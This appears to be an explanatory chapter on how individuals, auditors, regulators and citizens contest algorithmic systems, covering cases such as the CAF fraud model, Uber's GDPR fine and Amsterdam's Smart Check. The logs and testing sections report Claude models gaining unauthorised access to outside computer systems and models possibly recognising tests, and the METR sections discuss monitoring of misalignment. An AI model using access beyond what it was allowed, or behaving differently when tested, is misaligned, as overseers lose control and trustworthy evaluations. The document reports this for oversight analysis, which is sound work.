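Sometimes an agency applies its rules correctly, but the rules themselves are the problem. For *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues discussed such a case with 14 European experts on AI regulation. The CAF, which pays family benefits in France, uses a model to predict welfare fraud. The model covers 13 million households and flags about 100,000 a year for investigation. The experts advised both the agency and a fictional woman whom the model had flagged. One expert thought she "doesn't stand a chance", because the indicators counted against people like her and she could hardly change them.

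A better explanation of the model would not have helped her much, because people can already read it. The CAF uses logistic regression, which gives each input a weight, much as the loan formula does, and turns the total into a probability. If the agency followed its own rules, she has no mistake to point to, but many cases like hers may reveal a pattern that discredits the whole system. The experts therefore distinguished individual challenges from collective ones, and challenges in court from those outside it.

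| | Outside court | In court |
|---|---|---|
| One person | An appeal to the bank, or a complaint to an ombudsman | A lawsuit over one decision, such as CK's against the Austrian credit agency |
| Many people | A joint complaint to a regulator, or a protest such as the one over A-level grades | A lawsuit for a whole group, such as the one over Idaho's Medicaid formula |

An individual challenge suits the applicant with the namesake, who needs one file corrected, but it does little for anyone else. One expert observed that people who complain usually want to protect their own privacy and freedom rather than everybody's. A bank can take advantage of this by quietly granting the loan to anyone who complains loudly enough and leaving the formula unchanged.

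Collective challenges can change the formula, but they need an organisation that finds the affected people and takes up their case. They also need different information. Schmude and colleagues distinguish descriptive explanations, which cover how a system works, from normative ones, which cover why an organisation uses it and on what authority. Yurrita (2023) similarly argues in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that people need the reasons for a system's development and deployment. A group that objects to the bank's cut-off of 45 would want to know who chose it and how much risk the bank meant to accept.

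Courts can compel an unwilling bank or agency to act, but they can't hear every complaint about an algorithm. Most of the experts knew far more about court remedies than about alternatives such as mediation. Several worried that the alternatives were hidden or missing, and one said people could not properly use their right to contest without help. Another warned that if an agency made challenges easy, it would be "submerged by requests". Collective complaints could ease that burden, because a regulator can investigate one pattern instead of thousands of separate appeals.

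### The Uber drivers

A collective complaint against Uber, made outside court, led to one of the largest penalties so far for automated decisions. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber automatically blocked drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when their customer ratings were too low. Some blocks were temporary, but drivers earned nothing through Uber while blocked, and those whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently.

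*Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026), a notice from the EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, describes a complaint against Uber by 171 French drivers. They filed it with the CNIL, France's data protection authority, with help from the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights league. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" procedure gives a company one lead authority for cross-border cases.

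The Dutch authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers, in breach of Article 22, and had not told them enough about those decisions, in breach of Article 13. It fined the company €824,990,000. Uber has stopped the violations but appealed the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

None of the parties could have achieved this alone. The drivers knew that Uber had blocked them and what they had lost, but a single driver could not easily tell whether a person at Uber had looked at the case or whether the same thing was happening to others. The league combined 171 complaints, which made them harder to dismiss as isolated mistakes. It also meant that each driver did not have to work out which authority to approach and which law to cite. The drivers could complain to the CNIL in their own country, although it was not the lead authority for Uber. The Dutch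 authority had the power to investigate the company and fine it. The courts now have to decide whether it used that power correctly, and they may reduce or cancel the fine.

The drivers got this far even though Uber had told them too little about its automated decisions. They did not need to know how its software calculated suspicion, because the main legal question was whether a person had taken part in the decision. An attribution or a counterfactual would not have shown this, because it depends on how Uber organised the process. The lack of information might have ended an individual appeal at the first step, but a regulator examined it and found that it was a violation in itself.

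The drivers have gained less than the size of the fine suggests. The EDPB announced it almost four years after the latest incidents. The finding that Uber made decisions unlawfully does not establish whether any particular driver had committed fraud or deserved a low rating. A GDPR fine also does not compensate the people who complained, so drivers must claim any lost income separately.

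## How auditors and regulators examine a system

Establishing how Uber decided to block its drivers took an authority with the power to investigate. Auditors and regulators usually need information that no explanation of a single decision contains. Suppose 500 people from each of two districts apply to the bank for a loan, and the bank approves 300 in the north and 210 in the south. Applicants from the south are then 70% as likely to get a loan as applicants from the north. All 290 refusal letters sent to the south could be accurate without any of them revealing this difference.

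Applicants in the south might have more debt, so the gap does not prove discrimination. But the water company in the south might report a bill as missed after five days, and the one in the north after thirty. The 8 points for a missed payment would then penalise people for where they live. An auditor could discover this only by knowing where the developer got its data, which neither the formula nor a feature attribution would show. The auditor would also want to check whether loan officers overrode more refusals in the north, which is possible only if someone recorded the overrides.

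Averages for a whole system can also hide problems. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) describes a fraud detector that lacked an adequate explanation for 23% of its decisions overall, but for 62% of those on transactions above $10,000. Pathak does not name the company and devised the measure of adequacy himself, so the case is only an illustration.

### What the documents contain

The technical documentation for the loan formula might record why the developer chose 8 points and which alternatives it rejected. Such documentation is often the only source for the reasons behind a design, but it leaves out choices that people made without noticing. If the developer never knew that the two water companies count missed bills differently, the documentation will record only that the data include missed payments.

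A model card is shorter and often public. It can show, for example, that a model makes more mistakes about women than about men, but only if the developer tested for that and reported the result. A card that gives error rates only by sex and age would not show the gap between the two districts.

Before deployers start using a system, they write impact assessments that set out whom it could harm and what they will do about it. Under the GDPR, a bank that automates lending decisions must assess the risks to applicants, and must consult the data protection authority if it cannot reduce a high risk. It does not have to publish the assessment. An auditor can compare the bank's predictions with what happened. If the bank predicted that approval rates would differ by at most 5 percentage points between districts, it must explain a gap of 18 points. Any harm that nobody at the bank thought of will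 be missing from the assessment, which is a good reason to ask people outside the bank what they fear.

### What logs show, and to whom

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these documents, which are records about a system, from records the system produces as it runs, such as logs of its inputs, its outputs and what users did with them. Logs can show what actually happened, which is useful because documents often describe what should happen. With the bank's logs, an auditor could rerun every refusal in the south without the missed payments and count how many become approvals.

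Auditors and regulators cannot examine data that nobody kept. South Wales Police used a facial recognition system that deleted the images of people it did not match, to protect their privacy. Chappidi and colleagues note that this made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. Logs may also be deleted before someone needs them. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, an employer will generally have to keep a hiring system's logs for at least six months, so a candidate who sues after eight months may find that the logs are gone.

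Even complete logs are useful only if someone finds the right entries. Anthropic found that several of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access they were not supposed to have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search for such cases. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, an evaluation group, it came across a set that the scan had missed, which led to a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which a first filter flagged 9.2 million, and found no other incidents as serious.

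METR's involvement therefore helped before it had read the transcripts. However, Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. If the reviewing model shares the blind spots of the models it was checking, the search could have missed incidents that a person would have recognised.

### How record-keeping changes the organisation

*Accountability Capture* takes its title from what the researcher Philip Agre called "capture" in 1993. A computer can track work only after someone has divided it into units the computer can record, and employees then adapt to those units. Some employers, for example, measure office attendance by counting how often staff tap their badges at the door. Employees responded by tapping in, having a coffee and leaving, so Amazon required visits of at least two hours.

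Chappidi and colleagues argue that records kept for accountability have the same effect. At the bank, loan officers might have to choose the reason for each override from a list of six. An officer whose reason is not listed could record the nearest one, which would be false, or avoid the problem by accepting the score and making a worse decision.

The researchers surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who worked with or managed algorithmic systems. Of these, 87 said their organisation recorded information about its system automatically, and 47 said it also kept some records by hand. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the changes were positive. One said colleagues had become "more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant".

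But 23 respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One had seen people make "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets and reverse them after the audit. An auditor who looked only at the current data would have found nothing wrong. A log that keeps every earlier version of an entry would expose the changes, and so might a second, unannounced visit.

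Organisations can also use records for purposes other than accountability. Forty-seven respondents said their organisation used them to monitor or improve staff performance, while 31 mentioned legal compliance. Employees who expect their managers to use an override log against them have a reason to stop overriding, and one respondent described an "Orwellian feeling" at work. The survey relied on individuals' accounts of their own organisations, and most respondents had five years' experience or less. It shows that these problems occur, but not how often people falsify records.

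### Testing the system and looking inside it

An auditor can also test a live system, for instance by changing only the postcode on applications. The results reveal what the system actually does, whatever the documentation says. They don't reveal why, and they are a poor way to find rare faults. If a system goes wrong in a share p of cases, the chance that n random tests all miss the fault is

(1 − p)ⁿ

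If a fault affects one case in 10,000, an auditor who runs 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of missing it. The auditor would need about 30,000 tests to reduce that chance to 5%. A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor who can only send queries and read the answers cannot examine an AI system rigorously. They wanted auditors to have access to the model's weights and internal calculations, and to be allowed to train it further. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a failure, instead of guessing. Further training can bring out a dangerous ability that the model's refusals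 normally hide. Inspecting the internals may also help auditors find the cause of a fault, which makes the fault easier to correct.

Developers worry that auditors could leak or steal the weights. Casper and colleagues suggested that the developer could keep the model on its own computers and let auditors run their tools remotely, or have them work at a secure site.

Their argument is strongest when an auditor wants to rule out a fault. Queries can be enough to prove one, for example if changing the postcode reliably turns approvals into refusals. Access to the internals also leaves a lot hidden. Someone with the loan formula has the whole model but still doesn't know about the water companies, or how often officers override the score. So Casper and colleagues also asked for access to the documentation, code, data and results of the developer's own tests.

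Some evaluators have since gained much more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited written reasoning. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). All these arrangements are voluntary.

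### Checking explanations against the law

An auditor without access to the model can still learn something by examining the explanations that people receive. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a system, first released in December 2025, that checks decisions about CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. A county that refuses or ends benefits must send the person a notice that gives the legal basis.

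A language model translates the CalFresh regulations into logical rules, each linked to its source, and then translates the reasoning in the notice in the same way. A program called a solver checks whether the notice's reasoning, the decision and the facts of the case are consistent with the rules. If they are not, the solver returns a small set of rules that cannot all hold, so the auditor knows where to look.

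In one case, San Diego County ended the benefits of a man who lived alone, because his income was too high. The relevant rule is

income > limit for household size → not eligible

He had $728.11 a month in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits. The total, $2,678.41, was above the $2,082 limit, so the notice passed. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" and left the reason unchanged, the solver found a contradiction and identified the income rule involved.

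Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla repeated this with 50 cases from California's public register of appeals, testing each in its original form and with the decision reversed. The system distinguished consistent from inconsistent versions about 98% of the time. It was less accurate at identifying the correct rule, with scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship, where 1 is perfect.

The test was easy because any caseworker would notice a notice that approves benefits on the grounds that the applicant earns too much. Real errors are likely to be subtler, and the study doesn't report that the system caught any real notice that broke the law. The San Diego case suggests one such subtle error. The man said that someone had told him his unemployment benefits would not count as income. They do count, but if the county had included money that the law excludes, the total would still have exceeded the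 limit. The system would probably have passed that notice too, because it retrieves only the rules that a notice relies on.

A pass therefore means that the stated reason would justify the decision if the facts are right. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla stress that a failure means the explanation is inadequate, and that the decision may still be correct. A regulator could still use such a system to pick out, from thousands of notices, those that need a lawyer's attention.

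### Who chooses the auditor

The same materials can lead to different findings depending on whom the auditor works for.

| Audit | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor usually sees | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The developer or deployer | Almost everything | The developer or deployer |
| Commissioned | The developer or deployer, which also pays | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the client, unless a law requires publication |
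| Independent | The auditor, or the law | Public documents and answers to queries, or more if the law compels disclosure | The auditor |

Internal auditors can catch a fault before the system is in use, but they report to managers who may want to release it on time. Commissioned auditors come from outside, but those hoping for another contract have a reason to be lenient. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, leaves employers to hire the auditor who checks their hiring tools for bias. Academics, journalists and advocacy groups have no client to please and can choose their own questions, though they usually have difficulty getting access to the system.

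Organisations can combine these types. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assessed the risk of harmful actions by Anthropic's models. The company published it with two reviews, one by employees who had not written it and one by METR, so readers could compare what insiders and outsiders found convincing.

METR does not fit neatly into the table. It controls its own methods and conclusions, but the company decides what METR may see and can restrict what it publishes.

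### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The bank's formula has one purpose, so an auditor can ask whether it serves that purpose lawfully. People use Claude, a general-purpose model, for anything from writing letters to programming, so nobody can list every decision it will influence. Developers of such models have started to publish long arguments that the risks are acceptable.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers the period up to 15 July. One section deals with misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage. It rated the risk of a catastrophe as low, up from very low in February.

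In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, while the public had a redacted one. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR says that none of its conclusions changed after the company's comments.

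The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to Anthropic's training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

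The public had the right conclusion, as far as METR could tell, but too favourable a picture of the reasons for it. The reasons matter because a conclusion that depends on the models' limited abilities stops being valid once the models improve.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on whether its models could automate research and development. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

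The August report included a new section on the same subject. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the section. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement may have been true, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and that the true figure might be higher, which a critical reader would most want to know.

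Accounts written by the party under review are still useful. The same report revealed that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against helping anyone build biological weapons did not cover its contractors' conversations with Claude. The gap affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outsider could hardly have discovered this. But a company can admit failures and still present the remaining evidence too favourably, so the most useful thing a reviewer can do is compare the published account with the underlying material.

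### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably bar METR from auditing Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

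The objection about authority is correct, and the one about social ties is reasonable. But METR still criticised the company publicly in its reviews, despite those ties. Readers have more trouble judging whether it should have been harsher, because they cannot see the relevant evidence.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks companies' safety claims are currently too vague for anyone to verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she recommends that evaluators investigate these claims and publish as much of their evidence as possible. She expects that other scientists could then reach their own conclusions and more easily spot an evaluator who was too friendly to a company.

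Anthropic's redactions limit how far METR can follow this advice. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers move faster. This is a better reason than Idaho had for hiding its Medicaid formula, since faster progress could add to the risk. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

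### Powers to inspect

A regulator can examine a system without the company's consent. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can already audit an organisation, enter its premises and order it to hand over information. From December 2027, the authorities that enforce the AI Act will also have access to the documentation and training data of high-risk systems such as credit scoring. They will be able to demand the source code only if they need it to check compliance and other methods have proved insufficient.

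The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can require a developer to supply documents and information. It can also evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if this material does not establish whether the developer complies or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU. The developer must then provide access, which can include the source code. The Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

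The Commission can also fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. METR could only criticise the miscounted survey answer, but a similar mistake in a reply to the Commission could be an offence. This gives developers a reason to check their accounts more carefully before sending them.

The public may not learn more as a result of these powers, because the Commission has to protect trade secrets. The powers apply to models that a developer has placed on the EU market. Anthropic's August report covers an internal model, called Model 2, that the company does not plan to release. It is doubtful whether the Commission could demand to examine such a model. METR has no legal powers, but it has read Anthropic's unredacted account of Model 2.

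## How citizens and workers take part in governing a system

Auditors and regulators can establish whether a system works as its developer claims and whether it obeys the law. Their findings do not settle how much risk a bank should accept, or whether a city should score welfare applicants at all. Citizens and workers can have a say in such choices, but they need a different kind of explanation from the one a refused loan applicant needs, because they have to understand a plan that can still be changed rather than a decision the bank has already made.

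In 1969 the American policy adviser Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation on a "ladder" by how much power they gave citizens, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. The table ranks the forms common in AI the same way.

| Form | What participants can do | What they need explained | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Read about a system and object elsewhere | Its purpose, data, safeguards and test results | Before use, and after every evaluation |
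| Consultation | Comment on a plan | The alternatives, and which choices are still open | Before the organisation settles on a design |
| Citizens' jury | Hear evidence for days and vote, usually without binding anyone | What each option gains and gives up | Before an authority sets a general policy |
| Advisory council | Give formal advice, often over years | The inputs, results by group, and what became of earlier advice | At each stage, including after tests |
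| Joint design | Set part of the system themselves | What their own choices would do in real cases | While they are choosing |
| Veto | Stop the system | All of this, and evidence that the system is needed | Before its introduction and before major changes |

A form of participation can lose much of its power if the organisation explains the system late. An advisory council that first hears of a model after the contracts are signed can do little more than someone reading a register of AI systems.

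Most participatory AI projects give people little power over the system. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 research papers that called their approach participatory and found that most consulted people on individual details, while few let them make the key decisions. A bank that worked this way would ask loan applicants how to word the refusal letter but not whether to count missed payments.

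### Registers and juries

Amsterdam and Helsinki set up the first public algorithm registers in 2019, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026). By April 2026 the Dutch national register described more than 1,300 algorithms from over 500 public bodies. The ministry official responsible for the policy calls registration "just the starting point". Readers can learn from a register that a system exists, though they cannot change the system through it. Many challenges to a decision fail because people don't know the system exists.

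In 2019 Sabine van der Veer and colleagues at the University of Manchester organised two citizens' juries of 18 people, who spent five days considering how much accuracy a system should give up to be explainable. The jurors chose between three systems in two medical settings, in recruitment and in criminal justice. The more accurate systems were harder to explain. The jurors preferred accuracy in medicine, but in recruitment and criminal justice they valued explainability at least as highly, partly because it would help people improve their prospects and help staff find bias.

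The juries show that members of the public can weigh such a question once someone has explained it, and that their answer depends on what the AI is used for. But 36 people in one country are a small sample, and the organisers had built the trade-off into the options. A developer who can make an interpretable model just as accurate doesn't face that choice. In more recent and broader work, IEAI (2025), an AI ethics institute in Munich, used workshops with Amsterdam residents to develop a method for finding out what people value in a city's use of AI.

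### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the investigations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story through interviews with the model's builders and opponents. The technical results come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

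The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a contribution from each input, as the loan formula does, but allows a contribution to follow a curve instead of a straight line. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses, but not nationality, gender or age. A score above 0.56 sent the application to an investigator. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of them labelled as justified, although caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of people.

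In autumn 2021 the team presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. The team explained the model's purpose, its data, the factors it considered, the bias analysis so far and the effect on caseworkers' jobs. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop the experiment because it "affects the fundamental rights of citizens". The city's own account, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), credits the council with valuable input.

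Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the council objected to inputs such as year of birth, the amount of personal data used, and the lack of transparency and democratic control. The council also thought that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. That figure leaves out the honest mistakes that investigators also correct, but most of the applicants scored would still have done nothing wrong.

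The city removed age and reduced the number of inputs, but it refused to stop the project. Its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved it. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported it, and said there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system.

### Bias tests and reweighting

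In May 2022, two months after the council's letter, the city ran the model on recent applications. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives four ways to compare how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
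| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the four measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the second. The third row is the product of the first two (for non-Dutch applicants, 0.5304 × 0.3333 = 0.1768). A flag on a non-Dutch applicant was more likely to be right than a flag on a Dutch applicant, but the model flagged so many non-Dutch applicants that a larger share of them faced a needless investigation.

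The city chose to equalise the third measure because it wanted every group to bear the same burden of wrongful investigations. This cannot also equalise the fourth, because in these results about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of each whole group, the chance of being flagged for an applicant who needed no investigation would have been 19% for Dutch applicants (10/53) and 25% for non-Dutch applicants (10/40). An explanation of the model cannot determine which of these measures is fair.

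The tests also showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city tested its caseworkers too, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and it did the reverse among the other cases. The two groups' shares of wrongful flags became almost equal. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened, and the city had not checked for it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to people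 with particular combinations of traits, such as women with a migration background.

### The pilot and its end

The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot that ended in August 2023. The bias reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing the applications that warranted one.

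Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to outperform the old method, false positives fell, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there were no caseworker results for the same applications to compare it with. The model probably flagged too many applicants because more than half of the cases it had learned from merited investigation, which made a threshold of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain.

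De Koning's team wanted to keep testing for about 12 more months, but De Zwart advised the city to stop. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. The elected city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

By then, the municipality had abolished the Participation Council. It did so in January 2024, saying that an evaluation had found the participation system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check. The municipality promised a new system and said it would consult organisations that represent benefit recipients in the meantime.

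### What explainability contributed

The team could name every input, so council members who were not statisticians could object to the use of year of birth and have it removed. Explainability also fitted the advice in Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, which concludes that models selecting welfare recipients for reinvestigation must be explainable and that Rotterdam's model could not meet this requirement.

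The city also gave journalists several versions of the model, which they used to score an invented applicant. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing real applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and officials ran them on the records and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as a first, to the newsroom's knowledge. The arrangement required trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, but outsiders could check a public system without seeing anyone's file.

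Counting the wrongful flags in each group revealed the bias. Nobody could have found it by reading the list of 15 inputs, because nationality was not one of them. The same count would have worked on an opaque model.

Explainability also did not answer the council's main objection, that the city should not score welfare applicants at all. The city responded with a better model. Its advisers could change the inputs but not the decision to go ahead, and they gave their advice before the most important test results existed. Elected politicians had even less influence at that stage. They heard about the project in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start, and Green city councillor Elisabeth IJmker felt they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

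The alderman stopped the project 20 months after the Participation Council gave its advice, once the pilot had produced results he could not defend. Openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a crucial role, and the concerns that ended the project resembled the council's. The advice probably made the pilot's results harder to dismiss, but there is no evidence that the advice alone would have stopped the project.

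When the city stopped using the model, it went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased. Critics of the model can easily overlook this. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, readily agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said the council had always maintained this. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times.

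Residents would learn little of this from the official Algorithm Register. Its *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still states that the model treats groups more equally and selects cases better than caseworkers do. The entry gives no pilot results, so a reader could reasonably conclude that Amsterdam had abandoned a system that worked.

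Other authorities have filled their advisory bodies with specialists. Rotterdam's Algoritmeadviesraad consists of academic experts on urban algorithms, and the French benefits agency has an ethics committee. Experts need less help to follow a technical file, but they are less likely to know what a home visit by an investigator is like. A city could use both kinds of council, provided that it did not treat the experts' approval as an answer to the recipients' objections.

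### Designing an algorithm together

Participants have more power when they set the rules themselves. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with a service that takes surplus food from donors to organisations that distribute it. Each delivery raises a conflict between efficiency and equity, because the nearest organisation may not be the one whose clients need the food most.

Participants compared pairs of possible recipients, and a program used their answers to build a model of each person's priorities. For each new donation, every model ranked the organisations, and the algorithm combined the rankings by giving points for each place. Suppose the choice is between the nearest food pantry, one in a poor district and one that has had no recent donations, with 2 points for first place and 1 for second. A volunteer's model ranks the nearest pantry first and the one in the poor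 district second. A recipient organisation's model ranks the pantry without recent donations first and the one in the poor district second. A staff member's model ranks the pantry in the poor district first and the one without recent donations second. The pantry in the poor district wins with 4 points, although only one model ranked it first. The pantry without recent donations gets 3 points and the nearest gets 2.

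Participants need explanations to check whether a model represents their own views before it starts voting for them. Someone who sees that their model always prefers short journeys may realise that they care more about poverty than their answers suggested. Participants felt confident that the models reflected their beliefs, and *WeBuildAI* reports that taking part also improved procedural fairness.

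A person's confidence in the model is weaker evidence than a comparison of its choices with their own in new cases. The researchers also designed the voting method and the framework people used to express their priorities. Joint design worked partly because everyone involved wanted the food to reach people. In Amsterdam, the participants disagreed about whether to have an algorithm at all, and a vote on how to weigh its inputs would not have let them refuse it.

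*The Right to AI* (2025) draws on WeBuildAI and a similar project to argue that people are more likely to trust and engage with AI tools when they understand how and why the tools use certain data. The Participation Council is a counterexample, because it opposed the plan as much after three meetings explaining it as it had before. An organisation that explains a plan should expect some people to understand it and still reject it.

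### Workers on digital platforms

Workers can have an advantage over welfare applicants, because unions and elected representatives can speak for them and the law may require an employer to listen. The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) extends this to companies that organise work through apps, such as ride-hailing and food delivery. About 43 million people in the EU do such work.

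Suppose a delivery platform plans to rank couriers by how many orders they accept and block those with low scores. Under the directive, before using the system, the platform must give the couriers' representatives a detailed written account of the data, the main factors and their relative importance, and the grounds for blocking an account. It must give each courier a shorter version by their first working day and before any change that affects working conditions, and the full version on request. Uber's drivers, who had been told too little about its automated blocks, would have had a much better starting point with this information.

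Early information gives representatives a chance to find a bad rule before it harms anyone. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders by reducing their access to shifts if they had missed work, even through illness or a strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). A representative who saw missed shifts on the list of factors could have found the problem just by asking what happened to riders who were ill.

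The platform must also consult employees' representatives before it introduces or substantially changes such a system. The representatives can choose an expert to assist them, and the platform must pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country and the cost is proportionate. At least every two years, the platform must involve the representatives in evaluating the effects of its automated decisions and send them the findings. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, it must take the necessary steps, which can include changing or abandoning the system.

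A courier can ask for an explanation of a single decision and discuss it with a contact person who has the authority and training to deal with it. Only a human may suspend or close an account, and the courier must have written reasons by the day this takes effect. Couriers or their representatives can then request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. Review may matter a good deal, because in a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared.

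A platform that has listened to the representatives can still go ahead without their agreement. German works councils have more power. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. The works council can delay a system and often obtain changes, but it may not be able to prevent it.

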